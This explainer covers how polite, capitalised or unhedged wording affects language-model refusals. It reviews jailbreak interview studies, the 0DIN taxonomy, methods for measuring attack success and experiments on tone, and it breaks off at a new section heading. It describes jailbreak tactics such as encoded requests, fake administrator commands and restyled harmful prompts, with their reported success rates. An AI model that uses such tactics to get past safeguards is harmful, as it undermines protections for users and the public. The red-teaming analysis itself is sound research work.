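# Politeness, capital letters and unhedged requests: how wording affects language-model refusals

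## What are these phrasing tactics, and where do they come from?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing and produces text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train the models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud, and people have traded advice on getting past these refusals ever since ChatGPT appeared. Some of the advice concerns only wording, including asking deferentially, putting the important words in capitals, and leaving out softeners such as "maybe" or "if possible". Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on politeness, very few on capitals, and almost none that isolate softeners from the rest of a request.

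### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in text that comes mostly from the web. It picks up grammar, facts and many styles this way, but also the web's worst material. *Student-Teacher Prompting for Red Teaming to Improve Guardrails* (Revilla Llaca, Leskoschek and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason developers have to correct models afterwards. Developers then train the model on example conversations and on ratings of its replies until it behaves like an assistant. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model which requests to refuse. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of what the user asked.

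Safety training adjusts the same numerical weights that produce all of the model's text. A refusal is therefore a learned response to the words of a request, not the result of checking a list of forbidden questions, and in principle any of those words can matter. The results can be uneven. Revilla Llaca and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model, ten plain requests in each of ten categories of harm. The model gave no harmful replies in five categories, including incitement to violence, but it wrote false information in nine cases out of ten. Models also turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called a false refusal.

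A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give what its safety training should make it refuse. The same team wrote 180 of them for Vicuna-13B, covering all ten categories, including the five in which plain requests had failed. Attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, as they did, is called red teaming. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Developers use the results to retrain their models. The Royal Society's *Science x AI red teaming workshop note* describes a growing interest in red teaming among people who work on AI policy.

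### The three tactics

The tactics are easiest to see on a harmless request. The neutral wording is the plain version, against which an experimenter compares the others.

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Summarise this article in three sentences. |
| Servile | I would be so grateful if you would kindly summarise this article in three sentences. Thank you! |
| Capitals for stress | Summarise this article in THREE sentences. |
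| Hedged | Maybe you could summarise this article in three sentences or so, if possible. |

Servile language is deferential or eager wording, such as humble requests, thanks and words like "gladly". The second tactic is using capitals for stress. The third is removing hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a statement or request. Removing the hedges from the last example in the table turns it back into the first.

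Servile language and hedging overlap a good deal in English. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) soften the command "Turn the music down" in two ordinary ways, by adding "please" or by asking "Could you turn the music down?" Both sound more polite, and the second is also a hedge because it turns an order into a question. Experimental materials show the same overlap. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) contains eight English wordings that human raters scored for politeness, from 6.80 for the most polite to 2.00 for the least. The most polite version opens with "Could you please" and invites the model to "feel free" to use a certain answer format. Lower-scoring versions use "You must" and "You cannot", and the rudest adds an insult and a veiled threat. Each step up in politeness tends to add courtesy and remove force, so an experiment that compares only the most and least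 polite versions cannot separate the effects of courtesy and hedging. For the same reason, a user cannot be as deferential as possible and as unhedged as possible in the same sentence, but can drop "could you" and still say thank you.

All three tactics leave the substance of the request unchanged. Other well-known jailbreak methods add a fiction, a decoding task or a reason to trust the user. For example, a role-play prompt might ask the model to summarise the article as a character in a story. An encoded prompt might give the request in Base64, which turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the model has to decode it first. A user might also falsely claim to have written the article and to own the rights to it. Persuasion principles, the social cues such as authority or prior commitment that are known to make people more likely to comply, often add new content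 of this sort too. *Say It Differently* (2025), an experiment on style in jailbreaks, relies on the same distinction between a change of style, which alters the surface of a request but keeps its meaning and story intact, and role framing, which does not keep them intact.

### The interviews behind servile language and capitals

Servile language and capitalizing, as named techniques, come from Inie, Stray and Derczynski's *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They wanted to know how and why people attack language models, an activity that had no agreed name at the time. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist, and someone who handled inventory at a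 weed farm.

*Summon a demon and bind it* is based on 1,603 minutes of recordings. The researchers marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags, then sorted the passages about methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They posted the first version in November 2023, and the journal *PLOS ONE* published the paper on 15 January 2025.

One of the 12 strategies is "stylizing", which means changing the style of a prompt in ways people believed made the output they wanted more likely. Every participant described some form of this. The researchers list five techniques under it: formal language, servile language, synonymous language (asking again in other words), capitalizing, and giving examples.

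The evidence for the two techniques relevant here, servile language and capitalizing, is very thin, with one participant for each. For servile language, P22 mentioned using the word "gladly". Inie and colleagues report the word without the sentence around it, so it is unclear whether it described how the user asked or how the model should answer. For capitalizing, P14 used capitals to create urgency. P14 is also the source of the entry on formal language, where the advice was to capitalize everything correctly, avoid spelling mistakes and keep to the point. The two habits are compatible, but they don't provide a general account of how capital letters affect a model.

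P14's advice was also partly about accuracy. In a passage on claiming authority, P14 explained that a model is "more likely to be correct" if the user writes like a professor setting an assignment than if the user writes in lowercase with misspellings. P14's hypothesis was that bad questions on the internet tend to attract bad answers, and that a model that has learned from the internet will reproduce the pattern. Another participant, P10, recommended giving examples because they fix most problems with a model's output, which need not be refusals. P28 distinguished prompt engineering, which gets a model to do what the user wants, from red teaming, which gets it to do what its creators did not want. But the same people did both, often in one sitting, and their prompt engineering tips ended up in a list of red teaming techniques.

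Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from what people report and leave hypothesis testing for later. They mostly decline to count how many participants held a view, arguing that if even one practitioner does something a certain way, then that is a way of doing it. This is a sensible rule for mapping an unfamiliar activity, but it means that a technique's place on the list shows only that somebody used it. The study contains no success rates for servile language or capitals and no comparison with neutral wording. Inie and colleagues suggest quantitative testing as future work.

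In some cases the interviews could not have shown which tactic worked, because a single prompt combined several. One participant, P20, described getting past a content filter by typing a supposed administrator's command in capital letters. The researchers classed this as prompt injection, an attack in which a user's text is passed off as trusted instructions. Even if it worked exactly as P20 remembered, the false claim to be an administrator could have been enough on its own, or the capitals could have helped by making the command look more official.

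The interview evidence is also old. Inie and colleagues call prompts "fragile" because a prompt that works today may fail tomorrow as developers update their models. Participants saw attacks stop working from week to week during the study, and by the time the researchers wrote up their findings, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that in everyday prompting, too, fixed templates become outdated and findings about one model or release date do not add up to lasting knowledge. The interviewees were working with GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, so whatever effect "gladly" had for P22 in the winter of 2022 is weak evidence about a model from 2026.

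### The 0DIN taxonomy

The techniques reached a wider audience through 0DIN, a programme that rewards people who report vulnerabilities in generative AI. It is run by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* states that its categories are based on the study by Inie and colleagues, but it presents them with a different degree of certainty.

The study uses "servile language" as a label and gives one word as an example. 0DIN's *Servile Language* entry expands this into a full paragraph, which states that users who write humbly, gratefully or eagerly "can influence the model" to respond more compliantly. Similarly, P14 wanted to create urgency by capitalizing, and 0DIN's *Stylizing* page presents this as a technique that directs the model to key terms, "enhancing the likelihood of receiving a desired output". Neither entry cites a model, a success rate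 or an experiment, but a reader unfamiliar with the study would reasonably take them for findings.

0DIN also appears to have copied some entries carelessly. Its definition of "Stylizing" is the one Inie and colleagues gave for Socratic questioning, a method of exposing a model's biases by alluding to social groups. In its *Jailbreak Taxonomy Reference Tool*, 0DIN puts the description of stylizing under "Switching Genres", which in the study covers poems, games and forum posts. For "Give Examples", 0DIN has the user ask the model for examples, whereas in the study the user supplies examples for the model to continue. Anyone who had tested the entries on real models would probably have corrected these mistakes.

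0DIN receives reports of working attacks, so its staff may know things that the taxonomy leaves out. But the titles of the roughly thirty disclosed vulnerabilities in its public index suggest disguised documents, fake worksheets and encodings, and none mentions politeness or capitals. Titles are a crude guide, since a prompt with a clever disguise may also say please, but they don't support treating either tactic as a proven attack.

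### Where the advice about hedges comes from

The advice to remove hedges has no clear origin as a tactic against refusals. It appears neither in the study's list of 35 techniques nor in the taxonomy that 0DIN built on that list, though 0DIN added several techniques of its own, such as misspellings and Morse code. It is also missing from the six types of attack that Revilla Llaca and colleagues adapted from an earlier guide by Derczynski, and none of those six is a matter of wording alone.

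The closest early written precedent for these tactics is advice on getting better answers. In *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) list 26 principles for writing prompts. The first is that users who want more concise answers needn't be polite and can drop "please", "if you don't mind" and "I would like to". The ninth is to use the phrase "You MUST", capitals included. For GPT-4, they report average improvements of 57.7% in answer quality and 36.4% in accuracy. Those averages pool principles as different as supplying examples, assigning a role and offering the model a tip, so they don't isolate the effect of softeners, and they don't measure refusals.

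P14's advice to keep to the point is even older, and it was also about giving good instructions. People probably began repeating a tip for getting sharper answers as advice about refusals, much as they did with P14's other habits, though nobody seems to have documented the shift. This shift would not be unusual. *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety* mentions urgency and flattery among the phrasings that may improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks, and these are closely related to capitals and servile language.

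0DIN advises users to add gratitude to a request, while Bsharat and colleagues advise them to delete it. Ordinary users seem to be moving towards deletion, though the reason is unclear. In a sample of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts, half from 2023 and half from 2025, Šekrst and Karlić found fewer markers of politeness in the later year.

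## How can the effect of wording on refusals be measured?

The interviews behind servile language and capitalizing include no comparison with neutral wording. An experiment that supplies one has five steps:

1. Take a request and write it in neutral wording.
2. Write another version that differs only in the feature under test, such as an added "please" or a word in capitals.
3. Send each version to the same model many times, in a fresh conversation each time and with the same settings.
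4. Label every reply, for instance as a refusal or as compliance.
5. Compare the rates for the two versions, then repeat the whole procedure with many other requests.

Researchers report the results as one of two rates. The compliance rate is the share of replies that do what the user asked, whether the request was harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a reply the experimenter judges harmful. If each request gets several replies, the attack success rate depends on how the experimenter combines them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate usually measures the share of goals an attacker reaches rather than the share of attacks that work. A researcher can therefore raise it just by allowing more attempts at each goal.

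How a researcher states the difference between two rates also matters. Suppose a model complies in 20 of 1,000 replies to the neutral wording and in 30 of 1,000 replies to a polite one. The compliance rate rises from 2% to 3%, which is an increase of one percentage point, or 50% in relative terms. "Politeness produces 50% more compliance" is therefore correct, but many readers would think the model now often complies, when it still refuses 97% of the time. The same data show refusals falling by about 1%, which sounds negligible. Giving both compliance rates, 2% and 3%, avoids the problem. In this example, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −0.4 to +2.4 percentage points, so politeness may have had no effect.

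### Keeping the request the same

Changing a request's wording without changing its content is hard. The hedged example in the previous section asked for a summary "in three sentences or so, if possible". A four-sentence summary satisfies that request but not the neutral one, so the hedge makes the task easier as well as softening the tone. A polite version of a harmful request might add a reason for asking, or ask for "some general information" where the neutral version asked for instructions. A higher compliance rate could then come from the changed content.

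Researchers can have people who don't know the hypothesis check that the neutral and polite versions ask for the same thing. They can also write several polite versions, since any one sentence has quirks of length and vocabulary, and compare two neutral versions. If refusal rates differ as much between the two neutral versions as between the neutral and polite ones, politeness is not a good explanation for the gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference noise alone can produce.

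Measurements can also mislead when the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that it included questions about using adult dating apps and about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set on the first attempt, with no jailbreak. A wording that raised compliance on borderline or harmless requests might only be correcting false refusals.

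### Labelling the replies

Many replies are neither a plain answer nor a plain refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the different kinds. It draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations. Researchers in that field treat a refusal as a threat to the other person's self-image, which speakers usually try to soften.

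Their taxonomy has three layers. The first records whether the reply delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for. For replies that deliver none of it, the second records the reason given, if any: that the model is unable to do it, that the model's rules forbid it, or that the request is wrong. The third records how the model expresses the refusal. It separates explicit from implicit refusals and lists eleven features that can accompany them, such as apologies, criticism of the request and offers of something else. The table applies some of these categories to an invented case in which a user asks for a complete chapter of a novel still in copyright.

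| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | The complete chapter |
| Partial compliance | The first two pages of the chapter |
| Refusal without a reason | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal based on ability | "I don't have access to the text." |
| Refusal based on policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to reproduce it." |
| Refusal based on ethics | "Copying it would be unfair to the author." |
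| Implicit refusal with an alternative carried out | A summary of the chapter, with no mention of the request for the full text |

Li and colleagues label each reply by how much of the requested help it gives, because a model may say that it can't help and then help anyway. They sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models and collected 3,200 replies. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, partially in 4%, and not at all in 77%. A safety filter blocked the remaining 2% before any reply appeared, so experimenters need a label for that outcome too.

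A yes-or-no label requires researchers to count partial compliance as either refusal or compliance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) use a five-level scale and count everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. A stricter rule would count only complete answers and group partial compliance with refusals. If polite wording turned flat refusals into partial answers, researchers would find a large effect under the first rule and none under the second. Reporting partial compliance separately solves this discrepancy.

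Most teams cannot label thousands of replies by hand. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports that many early studies instead counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase. This method misses implicit refusals, which made up 10% of the refusals that Li and colleagues analysed. It also becomes outdated as models change how they word refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%, so a search for "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all of the newer models' refusals.

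Most researchers now use a language model, called a judge model, to label the replies. Mu compared six automated evaluators with human labels. On a set of 400 replies that included refusals, the best evaluator agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. On a harder set with no outright refusals, a widely used judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the successes it reported were failed attacks.

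Schwinn and colleagues found much worse performance, with four established judges doing little better than chance on a balanced selection from 6,642 human-labelled replies. Much of the contrast with Mu's results probably arises because the study included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals and kept that judge's mistakes. The result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies, but it is a good reason to check by hand any reply that a judge flags as harmful.

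For a wording experiment, a judge that makes more mistakes on one version than on the other is worse than one that is equally unreliable on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 5% for both wordings and the judge recognizes 90% of real successes. If it wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes after neutral requests but 5% after polite ones, the measured rates are 6.4% and 9.3%. Politeness then appears to raise the success rate by about three percentage points, even though the true rate is the same.

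This could easily happen, because a polite request may draw a more polite reply, and judges react to tone. Schwinn and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. To guard against this, an experimenter can have people who don't see the requests label a sample of replies to each wording, then report the judge's errors separately for each.

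### Replies that vary by chance

A chat model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, collected five replies per request at each of four temperatures, and used a judge model to label the replies. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received differing labels, although the wording never changed. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the labels varied for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in hardware calculations and partly to the judge model's inconsistency.

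An experimenter who sends each version once and gets one refusal and one answer has therefore learned very little. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends drawing several replies to each request and averaging the results, and advises against lowering the temperature because that changes the behaviour under study. Each additional reply helps less than the last. In one of Miller's worked examples, two replies per request reduce the variance of the result by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from differences between requests, and only adding more requests can reduce it.

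### Counting a success if any wording works

Some researchers try several wordings and count a request as a success if any of them works. Suppose each wording has a probability p of success. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the wordings are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of 11 wordings independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%, even though no wording is better than any other.

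Assuming independence overstates the combined success rate, because some requests are harder than others whatever the wording. If half the requests have a 10% chance of success with each wording and the other half have none, each wording still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but at least one of eleven wordings succeeds for 34% of requests. That is still almost seven times the rate for one wording. A fair comparison would give the neutral wording eleven attempts as well.

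Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study drew 392 replies per request for its own method and needed only one to succeed, but it drew a single reply per request for the rival. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests with the dating-app questions to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Some of the requests were harmless, so this rate is weak evidence of danger, but it is close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model.

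Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance, a model that never complies will appear to comply with about 20% of requests after eleven attempts at each. Schwinn and colleagues found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes characters in a prompt and can try up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's false alarms.

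Testing many wordings raises the chance of a false positive. An experimenter who tests eleven wordings that have no effect, at the usual 5% level, has a 43% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect if the tests are independent. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Chandrahas (2026) applied such a correction to a published ranking of nine models, using *evalci*, a software library that automates the process. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

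### How many replies are enough

Small effects need large samples. Suppose an experimenter wants to be able to detect a rise in compliance from 5% to 8%. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The 5% is the significance level and the 80% is the power, as Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains. The number of replies needed for each wording is

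n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 replies per wording. Detecting the rise from 2% to 3% in the earlier example would take about 3,800. Large differences can be detected with far fewer samples. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* uses the same formula to plan a comparison of substandard medicines, where expected rates of 12.3% and 28.2% require only 97 samples per group.

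The formula assumes that all replies are independent, so 1,055 replies to a single request would not be enough. They would give a precise estimate of the wording's effect on that request but would not show its effect on others. If an experimenter draws ten replies to each of 106 requests, replies to the same request will tend to agree, so the true uncertainty will be larger than the formula gives. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage.

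Testing both wordings on the same requests gives a more precise estimate of their difference in refusals, because it removes the variation that comes from some requests being easier than others. By Miller's formula, this pairing halves the variance of the estimate when the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

When a new wording reduces refusals of harmful requests, it may have made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or less ready to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations.

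The theory needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The two measures are then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity, d′, is high when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. It is zero when the model refuses both equally often. Bias, c, measures how readily the model refuses in general, and is lower when the model refuses more readily. In the invented results below, both reworded versions reduce refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 80%.

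| Wording | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Reworded, version A | 80% | 4.3% | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| Reworded, version B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Version A makes the model more likely to answer any request, and it more than halves the false refusals. Version B makes the model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. An experimenter who tested only harmful requests could not tell these effects apart, because refusals would fall by ten points in both cases.

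Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's conversation. They wrote prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They expressed each priority at three levels of clarity, from a vague statement to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, and wrote three variants of each combination, for a total of 72 prompts. They tested 13 models and kept the users' requests the same. Ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests with every prompt.

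The system prompts changed bias much more than sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are removed. The prompt's priority (answering or refusing) had a value of .286 for bias and .080 for sensitivity. Average bias was .553 with the prompts that favoured answering and .302 with those that favoured refusing, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, this drop in bias raises refusals from about 74% to 82% of harmful requests and from about 4% to 7% of harmless ones. Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably change sensitivity, which depended mostly on the model.

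The evidence is weaker for the most advanced models. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests with each prompt in this analysis, and only eight of the 28 requests given to every model were harmful. The main pattern held when Gupta and Tanwisuth left these three models out. Their judge model's labels matched those of one human rater on 72 of 105 replies (68.6%). Most of the disagreements, however, concerned replies that offered a safe alternative, and the judge agreed on 18 of the 21 replies that the rater called refusals. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, and about a third of all replies were labelled as clarifying questions.

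The wording of a user's request may affect refusals differently from a system prompt, because a system prompt tells the model how to behave and "please" does not. The same design would still show whether it does, if the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so a change in wording could barely lower the false-refusal rate for them.

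## Does polite or servile wording lower refusal rates?

Three experiments have compared how often models complied with harmful requests when the wording was polite, deferential or flattering and when it was neutral. The earliest found that politeness increased compliance a lot, but mostly in one model from 2023 and under only one of two system prompts. The two later experiments covered more models and many more requests. One found that politeness did not increase compliance on average, and the other found that models complied less after flattery. None included a model from 2026.

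### Disinformation from four OpenAI models

In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models for social media posts on eleven topics that attract false claims, such as vaccine safety, climate change and 5G. Each prompt combined a topic with an instruction and a description of Sam, an invented character who likes to spread disinformation. The instruction asked only for a post that Sam might write, so a model had to infer from Sam's character that the post should mislead.

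The instruction came in three tones. The polite version was a courteous question containing "please", the neutral version was a plain command, and the impolite version told the model that the user had no time to waste. The models wrote 19,800 posts over 30 runs. If the researchers divided the runs evenly, each rate in the table below is based on 1,100 posts, but the posts cover only eleven topics, and each tone was tested with only one sentence. Two of the researchers checked the posts independently and disagreed on fewer than 1% of them.

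The two newer models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, also required a system prompt, and Vinay and colleagues wrote two. They told the model that it was an AI assistant in the "neutral persona" and a helpful assistant in the "helpful persona". The table shows the share of replies that contained disinformation.

| Model | System prompt | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | None | 78% | 67% | 59% |
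| davinci-003 | None | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Neutral persona | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Helpful persona | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| gpt-4 | Neutral persona | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| gpt-4 | Helpful persona | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The widest gap, from 94% to 28%, was for gpt-3.5-turbo with the neutral persona. With the helpful persona, tone made almost no difference to the same model. Vinay and colleagues tested the helpful persona first. When tone had no effect, they suspected that the word "helpful" was responsible and switched to the neutral persona, where the effect appeared. They report both sets of results in the paper but only the neutral persona's in the abstract.

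The exact wording of the helpful persona is unclear. The researchers' methods section gives it as "You are a helpful assistant", but elsewhere they describe it as an instruction to help researchers who combat disinformation. The longer version would have given the model a respectable reason to write the posts, which could explain the high rates better than the word "helpful" alone. Either way, the system prompt mattered as much as the user's politeness. Changing it raised the rate for impolite requests to gpt-3.5-turbo from 28% to 94%, the same increase as making the requests polite under the neutral persona.

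Most of the effect of tone came from rudeness. For gpt-3.5-turbo with the neutral persona, polite requests scored 17 percentage points above neutral ones, while impolite requests scored 49 points below. For davinci-003, the differences were 4 and 42 points. The relevant comparison for adding "please" to a plain request is between polite and neutral wording, and that difference is much smaller than the one between polite and impolite wording.

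The gpt-4 results provide very little evidence about the effect of politeness because the model already produced disinformation in 99% of its replies to neutral requests. Polite wording could raise that rate by at most one percentage point. The rate fell to 94% after impolite requests, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The choice of wordings is a more serious problem. Vinay and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to write a polite instruction that was "likely to be fulfilled" and an impolite one that was "unlikely to be fulfilled". The model therefore chose sentences for their expected success as well as their tone, and the same model later showed the largest effect. The sentences also differ in content, since the polite and neutral versions ask for an example of a post, while the impolite version just asks for a post. Some of the difference could arise because an example sounds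 more like an illustration.

The rates are also only an indirect measure of refusals, because the researchers counted a reply as a failure if the model either refused or wrote an accurate post. A model that responded to the impolite instruction with a short, truthful post about vaccines would lower the success rate without refusing. This is a particular concern for the two davinci models, which predate much of the safety training that chat models now receive.

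All four models are old. OpenAI had retired both davinci models by the time the paper appeared in April 2025, and the versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 date from June 2023.

There is some independent evidence that models of that period refused more when users insulted them. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin and colleagues asked models to rate pairs of sentences containing stereotypes as positive, neutral or negative. With the rudest English wording, GPT-3.5 often refused to rate either sentence, and Llama 2 70B tended to refuse and give a long list of reasons. GPT-4 rarely refused. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 rarely refused even at the rudest level. Yin and colleagues give no refusal rates, and their observation concerns insults, so it only weakly supports the idea that courtesy helps.

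### Eleven styles and sixteen models

Panda and Rai ran a much broader test in *Say It Differently*. They took harmful requests from three public collections, with 156 from MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench. They put each request into eleven styles, including polite, flattering, pleading, fearful, curious and hostile, once with a fixed template for each style and once by having GPT-4.1 rewrite it. Counting the original, this gave 23 versions of each request. They sent these to 16 models at temperature 0, including several sizes of Llama and Qwen, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. They also used GPT-4.1 as the judge model.

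Their polite style comes closer to servile language in general than anything else in the three experiments. They define it as respectful and deferential phrasing, and their template for it gives thanks in advance.

Panda and Rai report that restyling requests raises attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points. The largest rise was for Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench, from 7.0% for the original requests to 64.5% for GPT-4.1's rewrites. Other models also had large rises. Averaged over all 16 models, the original requests succeeded 4.9% of the time on MultiJail, 32.1% on JailbreakHub and 10.4% on HarmBench, while the averages for restyled requests ranged from 20% to 49%, depending on the collection and the method of rewriting.

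Those restyled rates in the headline table must be the share of requests for which at least one of the eleven styles works. They are too high to be averages over the styles, since the highest rate for any single style, given in a second table in the paper, is 13.8%. The accompanying text supports this reading, as it describes the rises as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past a model's safeguards.

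Each request therefore had one attempt in its original wording and eleven in restyled wording. On MultiJail, the eleven styles succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, slightly less often than the original wording. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, eleven attempts would produce at least one success for 41% of requests. The reported rates on MultiJail are 20% for templates and 29% for rewrites, so repeated attempts alone could account for them. An attacker who can try eleven versions does benefit, but eleven plain paraphrases might have worked as well.

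The rates for single styles are more useful here. The first row of the table gives the average rate for the original requests across the 16 models, and the other rows come from the paper's breakdown by style.

| Wording | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (original) | 4.9% | 32.1% | 10.4% |
| Polite or formal | 4.4% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Flattering | 5.1% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
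| Desperate or pleading | 4.0% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Curious | 6.9% | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Kind or compassionate | 6.7% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Scolding | 2.6% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Threatening | 3.2% | 9.7% | 2.8% |

In Panda and Rai's results, politeness shows no average gain over neutral wording on any of the three collections, although they list it among the cues that models may have learned to associate with cooperation. Flattery matches neutral wording on MultiJail and does worse on the other two, and pleading does worse on all three. The fearful, curious and compassionate styles gain about two points on MultiJail and two to three on HarmBench.

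In the JailbreakHub column, all eleven styles, hostile and kind alike, score about 20 points below the original wording, and Panda and Rai do not explain why. The two tables may count replies differently for this collection, or the restyling may have lost something that made the original requests effective. That seems more likely than every change of tone making models so much safer. Until somebody explains the gap, the JailbreakHub figures are not good evidence that politeness reduces compliance, and the other two collections should carry more weight.

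For each style, the researchers also report how often a model gave a harmful reply to the restyled request but not to the original. For politeness, this happened with 2.7% of requests on MultiJail and 3.3% on HarmBench. However, politeness prevented more harmful replies than it introduced. On HarmBench, 7.8% of polite requests succeeded, so subtracting the 3.3% leaves 4.5% that succeeded in both wordings. The original wording succeeded 10.4% of the time, so about 5.9% of requests succeeded when neutral and failed when polite. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, like the varying labels that Larsen found for unchanged requests.

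Errors by the judge model, GPT-4.1, could also obscure differences of this size. On 400 replies that two people had labelled, it missed a harmful reply in 6% of cases and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. All 400 were replies to original HarmBench requests, so the check cannot show whether GPT-4.1 judges replies to polite or fearful requests differently.

The small advantage of the fearful and compassionate styles may not be due to tone. In the example Panda and Rai print, the fearful rewrite shifts the harmful aim from the user to a hypothetical other person, and the compassionate rewrite acknowledges that the subject is dark. Both changes affect what a reader would conclude about the user's intentions. The polite rewrite leaves the aim with the user and only makes the sentence more formal.

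### Nine short prefixes

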